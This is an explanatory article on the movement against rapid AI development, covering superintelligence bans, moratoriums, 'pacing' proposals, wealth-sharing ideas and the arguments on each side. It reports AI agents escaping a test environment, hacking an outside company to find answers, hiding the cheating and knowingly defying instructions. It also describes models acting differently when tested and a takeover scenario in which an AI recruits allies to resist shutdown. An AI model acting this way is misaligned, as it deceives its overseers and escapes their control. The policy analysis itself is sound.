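# Opposition to rapid AI development, and the proposals to halt it or share its wealth

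## What people object to, and what they ask for

Opposition to rapid AI development is a loose set of campaigns against how fast companies are building and deploying artificial intelligence. It first drew wide attention in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their strongest models for six months. By late 2026 its supporters included Nobel laureates, illustrators, rural townships, members of Congress and more than a thousand employees of the AI companies themselves. Some supporters want a law against the most powerful systems, and others want development to slow down. Many want only to keep data centers away from their homes, while others would let development continue and divide the profits.

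Gregory Ferenstein, who had just polled Americans on AI with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, said he did not think he had ever seen anything intensify so quickly. His remark appeared in a Wall Street Journal story that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in May 2026. According to the same story, AI had risen fastest in importance over the past year among the 39 political issues that the polling firm Blue Rose Research follows, but it still ranked below the economy, immigration and foreign policy.

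### The technology and its buildings

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term also covers the companies that build them, which people in the field call labs. The labs mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A single frontier model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question. Few of the campaigners object to single-purpose programs, such as one that only reads X-rays.

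An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training sets their values. The model predicts the next word in a piece of text, then software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. This repeats over trillions of words, and later rounds reward the model for completing tasks well. The arithmetic would take a single chip centuries, so the labs spread it over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. These chips have to sit close together, use at least as much electricity as a town, and need cooling. Data centers house them, and similar buildings run the finished model whenever somebody uses it. Investors have staked tens of billions of dollars on the labs getting ever more computing power, according to To Vima, and the labs have pledged much of that money to data center construction. People who want to slow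 AI development can therefore target data centers.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several labs name it as a goal. Definitions vary, which would matter a good deal in a law. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas set a lower threshold in their bill to ban the technology. According to their published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A model could meet that definition long before it met the institute's, and a prosecutor might argue that some models of 2026 already do.

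Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, with each generation speeding up the next. Researchers worry most about this combined with misalignment, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, defines as a system's goals or behavior diverging from what its developers intended. People building a new model have some months to notice a fault, but a model that builds its successor in days may pass the fault on before anyone has looked.

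Part of this loop already exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic disclosed that its own share was above 80 percent, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Code is only one part of research, which also involves choosing experiments and judging results. But *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from lab employees, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating research as a whole (reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi).

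### Three targets

People who say they are "against AI" may be objecting to any of three things. The first is the development of ever more capable models. People who object to this fear systems that nobody can control, or that give too much power to their owners, and the harm they fear is mostly in the future. They can hold this view and still like today's AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes many signatories who want AI tools for medicine and science but see no need for superintelligence to get them.

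Complaints about data centers are more immediate and local. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worry about electricity, water and land use, noise from generators and cooling systems, and strain on the local grid. Groups such as Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, back changes to town charters that keep out very large data centers (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A town can also refuse a data center, but not an AI model. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, similarly told Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, that blocking data centers gives people a tangible way to fight back against the power of technology companies.

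The third target is the use of AI in people's work. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has a grievance that would survive the closing of every data center in the county, and a guarantee that superintelligence will never arrive would not help either. What such workers want is a say over when an employer or client may use the tools. (Parents' worries about schoolwork and children's mental health resemble this, since they too concern use, though not at work.)

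Some people have more than one of these three complaints. Ndubisi Okoye, a Detroit muralist and advertising creative director, wrote to Michigan regulators to oppose a data center near Ann Arbor. He told the Journal that his reasons were the environment and his own prospects as an artist. A remedy for one complaint can leave the others unaddressed. If a township turns away a data center, the company can build in the next county and train the same model there.

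### Four degrees of restraint

Proposals to restrain AI differ in what they would stop and in what would end the stop.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing models above a stated capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

A moratorium is an official suspension of an activity for a set period or until conditions are met. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national moratorium on AI data centers with no end date. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it would be lifted once national safeguards are in place to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in its economic gains,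 and that it does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The condition about workers has as much to do with taxes and wages as with computers, and Congress could argue over it for many years.

Prohibition goes further than that. It is a legal ban with no end date, lifted only if stated conditions are met. The standard example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose conditions are broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.

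Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without stopping it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. Nolan points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. thezvi thinks the word "pacing" was chosen deliberately to set the letter apart from earlier calls for a pause or a shutdown, so that people who would have refused to sign those could sign this one.

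Campaigners and politicians use these words more loosely, so a proposal's name is a poor guide to how much it would stop. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called the 2025 statement a "superintelligence moratorium" in its newsletter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The Sanders and Casar bill combines two of the four, with a permanent prohibition on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written its rules.

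### Moving the money instead

Other proposals would leave AI development alone and redistribute the income from it. The best-known is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person without a work requirement or means test. Another is a public wealth fund, a state-owned pool of shares or other assets whose returns go to citizens or public services. In June 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to create such a fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

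Taxing an industry's gains conflicts somewhat with holding the industry back, since a fund that owns AI stock does better when AI companies do. Sanders supports both, which is coherent for someone who thinks that some AI should never exist and that the public should own a share of the rest.

### Pushback from two sides of the industry

"Industry pushback" can mean two things, and news coverage can confuse them. It can mean workers resisting AI in their trade, as Hollywood's screenwriters did when they struck in 2023 and won contract limits on its use. It can also mean the staff and leaders of AI companies asking for limits on what they themselves are building. By July 2026, Axios reported, co-founders and chief scientists at the leading labs were increasingly championing a campaign that had once belonged to AI skeptics, academics and local opponents of data centers.

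The people who run AI companies explain why they do not slow down by pointing to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs would both be safer if both slowed. If only one slows, it loses customers and influence while the danger hardly shrinks. Each lab therefore does better by not slowing down, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up in a race that neither wanted. Countries face the same problem. An outside party that can check on everyone and enforce a common rule would change these incentives, which is why the employees took their request to Washington.

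The labs disagree on this, both with one another and internally. OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* and says it helped shape the wording. But its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that Ruddock describes as aligned with the AI industry and that spent millions on the 2026 elections. OpenAI also later added its name to a letter from 235 companies defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets that letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on these models.

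### Chronology

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its pause letter.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety released an open letter acknowledging a risk of human extinction from AI.
- 22 October 2025: The institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, with signatories from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).
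- 25 March 2026: Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center moratorium bill.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic asked for a mechanism by which all countries could pause AI development together, which no other frontier lab had openly done before, by Axios' account.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.
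- 28 July 2026: Employees of several labs released *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 4 September 2026: The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to pace development together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- 3 November 2026: In the US midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local data center measures and went against the data centers in all but one, by Trapnell's count.
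- Early December 2026: Members of Congress put forward two new bills on frontier AI, one of which, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Six positions

Most people and groups in this debate hold at least one of six positions, and some hold several. Donald Trump is hard to place. Cappelletti reports that he was resisting calls for more oversight in September 2026. But his administration had already held back frontier models from general release, and in December the White House set a deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors.

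| Position | Who holds it | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence | The Future of Life Institute; scientists such as Hinton and Russell; Sanders and Casar | A legal ban; the institute would lift it given scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Slow frontier AI without stopping it | Many staff and some leaders at the labs; authors of state AI safety laws | Tools, laws and international agreements that can limit the pace |
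| Stop data centers | Residents' groups such as Conserve Ohio; Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Local bans, and state or national moratoriums on construction |
| Limit AI in particular trades | Artists, screenwriters and other workers | A say over when employers and clients may use AI |
| Share AI's wealth | Sanders, among others | Cash payments, or public ownership of AI company stock |
| Do not slow down | Leading the Future and its donors; many technology founders | Faster development and fewer restrictions |

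## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence mostly argue that companies may build it soon, and that current training does not reliably give a system the aims its makers intend. They say a superintelligent system with other aims could take control from humans. Since nobody can now show that superintelligence would be safe, they conclude that nobody should build it until someone can.

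The best-known version of the argument is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, whichever company or country builds it first.

Paul Christiano, an industry insider, holds a more hedged version of this view. He led alignment research (work on giving AI the aims its developers intend) at OpenAI, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety that Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence: there is "a high risk of an AI takeover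 within the next 3 years".

### How soon it could come

According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. The best evidence for short timelines is that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). But well-specified tasks are the easiest to score, and progress on them may overstate progress on work that needs judgment.

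*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, treats runaway AI as a stock plot from science fiction and argues that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar objection. Its *Banning AI superintelligence would be a historic mistake* (2025) argues that proposals for a ban rest on speculation and that today's systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats".

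Legislatures sometimes ban things that do not yet exist, as Britain did when it outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001. Supporters of a ban add that if superintelligence can resist its own removal, a law passed after it appears will come too late. The premise also does not have to be certain, and a one in ten chance that it is true would be enough for most of what follows. Skeptics are right, however, that a law must define something nobody has seen, which caused trouble when Congress tried it.

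### Whether training gives a system the right aims

Engineers train an AI model by adjusting its numbers until its output scores well, rather than by writing aims into it. Many different aims could produce the same good scores during training but very different behavior afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that developers grow these systems rather than craft them, compare the process to human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who liked sweet food, because sweetness was a sign of energy. Their descendants kept the taste but invented sucralose, which satisfies it with almost no calories.

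A mild form of this, called reward hacking, is already common. A model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they also tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, so they had not misunderstood them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

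One objection is that engineers find such faults and fix them, as they do with any software. The evolution analogy is also weak here, because AI developers can inspect their models, choose their experiences and retrain them, and natural selection has no equivalent. Christiano partly agrees, and expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and he mainly hopes that AI systems will solve the problem themselves as they improve.

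He also gives a reason to doubt that developers would notice a remaining fault. He told his Toronto audience that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator appears to be looking for, as Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026). A model that behaves well in testing may therefore behave differently in use. Grading models' work also gets harder for people as the models become more capable.

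All this supports the premise that training is unreliable. But neither the analogy nor the incidents so far can establish Yudkowsky and Soares's much stronger claim that training will almost certainly fail.

### Whether it could take control

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone, including the president, would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die, because a system that does not care about humans would put the energy and materials people need to survive to other uses.

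Christiano argues that an AI in a data center would not need its own army to resist the people who control its power supply. It could recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, from the government abusing AI, or from a technology company. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a chess game against the best computer program, where an amateur cannot predict the program's moves but can be quite sure of losing.

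This part of the argument has the least direct evidence. The July escape showed that containment can fail, but it didn't come close to showing that an AI could hold out against a state. Chess has fixed rules and complete information, while a real struggle for power depends on luck, factories and slow experiments. More intelligence would help with all of these, but nobody knows how much.

Estimates of the danger are therefore personal judgments. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). Over three years he puts it near 50 percent if the labs take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). If his one-year figure rests on the same assumptions as his one-in-three estimate for superintelligence, he thinks such a system would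 have roughly a 30 percent chance of taking over within that year. That is a terrible risk, but well short of the certainty in the book's title.

Many AI researchers see a serious risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 of them. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5 percent. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, so these estimates could be much too high or too low.

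### Who has to show that it is safe

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense institute, contrasts this with superintelligence, where leading scientists warn that no technical means of control is in sight. AI researchers have no theory comparable to the one that let the physicists work out the answer in advance.

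In its article, ITIF argues for monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead of a ban, which it expects would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security. More generally, no inventor can prove that a new technology is harmless, so a government that demanded proof would never allow anything. Supporters of a ban reply that monitoring incidents works only if people survive the incident and can correct the mistake. Casar says in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

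How one weighs this depends on the stakes as much as on the odds. Roussel and colleagues build a game-theory model in which going ahead carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They count the benefit of a safe success as 1 and the cost of a catastrophe as C. For a single developer with no rivals, the expected value of going ahead is then

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C,

which is negative whenever C is greater than about 5.7. Someone who thinks that losing control of the world would be six times as bad as a safe superintelligence would be good should therefore prefer never to build it. A temporary ban needs an even lower threshold, because most of the benefits would still arrive, only later. The model assumes, however, that a pause removes the risk entirely. If ten years of waiting brought no better understanding, the world would face the same gamble at the end of them. Two of the seven authors work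 at the Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban. (With rivals in the picture the calculation changes, and the race with China is the most common objection to stopping.)

Yudkowsky and Soares would prohibit research into more efficient AI methods, because they think banning large training runs is not enough. *Why a research ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* book website, points to a single 2017 paper that made today's language models practical. A few more such breakthroughs might allow powerful AI to be trained on consumer hardware, and any ban would then have to be far more intrusive and would fail sooner. They call this "very bad news, and not what we wish were true". ITIF's complaint about the freedom to think applies most strongly here, since a government would be deciding what scientists may study and publish.

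Christiano accepts most of the premises and makes a similar request, but for a pause with an attainable end. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the labs' work on algorithms. He wants them to stop only until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because he thinks a stolen superintelligence would leave the labs unable to slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

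### From a six-month pause to a ban

The first widely noticed demand was more modest than a prohibition. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so that labs and independent experts could agree on shared safety rules. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs refused, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", a line that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted three years later in support of a moratorium on data center construction. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

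No lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* cites this failure as a reason to expect nothing from further petitions. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not ask for any specific action. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it.

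The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is almost as short, but it specifically demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support for it. The text sets no computing threshold and does not mention existing models, so people who use and like current AI could sign it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety wrote about it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

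The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details on how to carry out a ban, and that doing so would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That work has begun with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), a model bill published on 4 December that would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. But the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban remain vague. It names no body that would certify a scientific consensus, so a few prominent dissenters might keep the ban in place for a long time, or officials might ignore them and lift it.

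Other groups protest or lobby legislators. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests and campaigns for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers know how to make them safe and the public can control them democratically. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, led by Andrea Miotti, mostly lobbies lawmakers for a treaty against superintelligence. By September 2026, there were bills for a ban in both the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

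### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most detailed attempt so far to write the argument into American law. It has three main layers.

The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill's text defines the term a little more narrowly than the published summary does. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

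The second is a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system needs only one of them to be illegal. They include the ability to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
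- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

When the sponsors announced the bill, they also spoke of banning systems that subvert commands to shut down.

The third layer is a pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. A single top-end chip of 2023 would need more than 300 years to do that many. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice this threshold, so it is slightly lower than the one in the 2023 letter, and most frontier models since then are above it. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

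People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty." The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to ban it everywhere.

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the second layer would outlaw AI that people already use. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, even inside a company. Yet the sponsors stated in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it.

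Schlangen seems to be right about the wording. The verb "possess" could even cover a business that had only downloaded such a model. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, but that answers a complaint about the third layer, not the second. A better defense is in the summary, which has the department supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". This suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair existing models and keep them. Repair might be hard in practice, because much of AI research consists of writing software, and a model that could no longer help with AI research might be little use for writing software.

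Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill for a different reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but rejects a permanent, unilateral ban. The five-step argument supports his objection to permanence, because it ends with the condition "until somebody can show it is safe". The *Statement on Superintelligence* ends with a similar condition, but the sponsors describe their ban on superintelligence as permanent. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

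Some people inside the labs support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team also endorsed the bill. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. That bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the larger bill does not do.

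### Consent, even if it is safe

Some supporters of a ban would keep it even if researchers solved the safety problem. A superintelligence that did what its owners asked would give those owners enormous power, and it would change work and government for billions of people who never agreed to it. On this view, a few companies have no right to make that decision for everyone else. When Sanders announced the bill, he said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". The second condition in the institute's statement has the same purpose, since scientific consensus alone would not lift the ban.

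This argument does not depend on any estimate of the risk of extinction, so someone who finds Christiano's numbers absurd can still accept it. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because the objection would no longer apply if the public agreed to the development of superintelligence.

Electricity and the internet spread without a vote, and requiring majority approval for new technology would have blocked many things that people later came to value. The usual reply is that people could still change course through ordinary politics after those inventions, but might not be able to after superintelligence. This reply reintroduces a worry about control, though a smaller one than extinction, that a company or government that owned an obedient superintelligence might become impossible to vote out.

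It is also unclear what would count as consent. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress, and the institute does not specify which in its statement. American approval would not amount to consent from people in India or Nigeria, whose lives would change as much. If an elected Congress votes down the Sanders and Casar bill, the labs could reasonably claim that the public has been consulted.

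## The case for slowing frontier AI without stopping it

Some people who are building AI also want to slow it down. Like those who propose bans, they worry that AI could become very powerful before anyone knows how to control it. But they also expect more capable AI to cure diseases and make people richer, and they think developers can make it safe given enough time. They therefore ask governments to limit how fast AI advances rather than forbid it.

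### What changed in 2026

No lab acted on the 2023 call for a pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so a delay would have given safety researchers little to study. Amodei compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show faults such as deception, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

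By then AI was also doing much of the labs' own research. Amodei says progress accelerated drastically around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). During testing, AI systems had also acted outside the limits their developers set, most seriously at OpenAI but also at other labs, including Anthropic. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

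The prisoner's dilemma still discourages any lab from acting alone on these worries. But Axios reported that by the end of July, the people who build American AI increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary.

### Pacing the Frontier

In their letter of 28 July 2026, the employees ask only that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Before making the request, they explain, in text reprinted by thezvi, that society may need the option to gain time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

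The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) gives the first day's signature count in its title. Notebookcheck reported 1,293 two days later, and Willison reported 1,324 soon after. Pachocki and Amodei signed, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). So did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival company.

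The letter asks only for the means to slow down, so even someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary today could sign it. That probably helps explain why so many senior people did. Five weeks later, three state lawmakers made a more urgent request in a letter to the labs, posted on the New York State Assembly's website. They called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, and to cooperate until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

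### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay turned the employees' request into a plan. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. Model training would continue throughout. Companies and governments need not take the plan's three steps strictly in order.

Amodei would begin by putting evaluators inside the labs. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside group, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, which provides a precedent. Amodei wants this because, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models,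 "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

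In the last step, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China, while recognizing that it would be hard to verify. Amodei would also keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials may not want an agreement that leaves those controls in place.

According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan by Parekh (2026), Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train frontier models, dissented. Parekh adds that Washington then called the whole thing a hoax.

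### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what Congress might enact. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and they have five parts:

- A company would assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal training.
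- Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before it helped to build its successors.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The newest idea is a waiting period before a lab can use a much stronger model for research into greater capability. Amodei does not object to labs using AI for dull research chores, such as writing code to filter data, which they have done for years. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement with no human intervention or understanding, so he would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Under a 60-day rule, a lab that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it for this research until 30 April, though its researchers could keep working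 with the previous model. In the version that Anthropic has adopted for itself, safety and security staff may use the new model straight away, which gives them a head start over colleagues who are trying to make the next one more powerful.

Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. Obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees strongly on both points. (He is the blogger behind thezvi.)

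Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks that its benefits are very large and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. He also thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed in advance.

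This last argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the probability of catastrophe as fixed, but it does not count against a pause. If careful choices reduce the risk, stopping for a while to make them might reduce it further. His case against a pause therefore depends mainly on his worry about authoritarian states, since a pause that only some countries observed could let the others take the lead.

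### OpenAI's limits

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different way to set the pace. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that wanting to keep people in charge is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would change over time, and labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

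Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that moves only when a lab has met a safety test can still hold the lab back for years. Whether it does depends on how hard the test is and who grades it. Altman and Brockman also needed a way to tell when a model had reached a limit, and they pointed to perplexity, a measure Pachocki had put forward earlier in November.

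Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the next three words of a text are already known, and a model gave the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, so here it is 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would score 1. For N words the formula is

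perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. It is about 1.39 for the first model in the example and 0.69 for the second. Pachocki wants labs to compare pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

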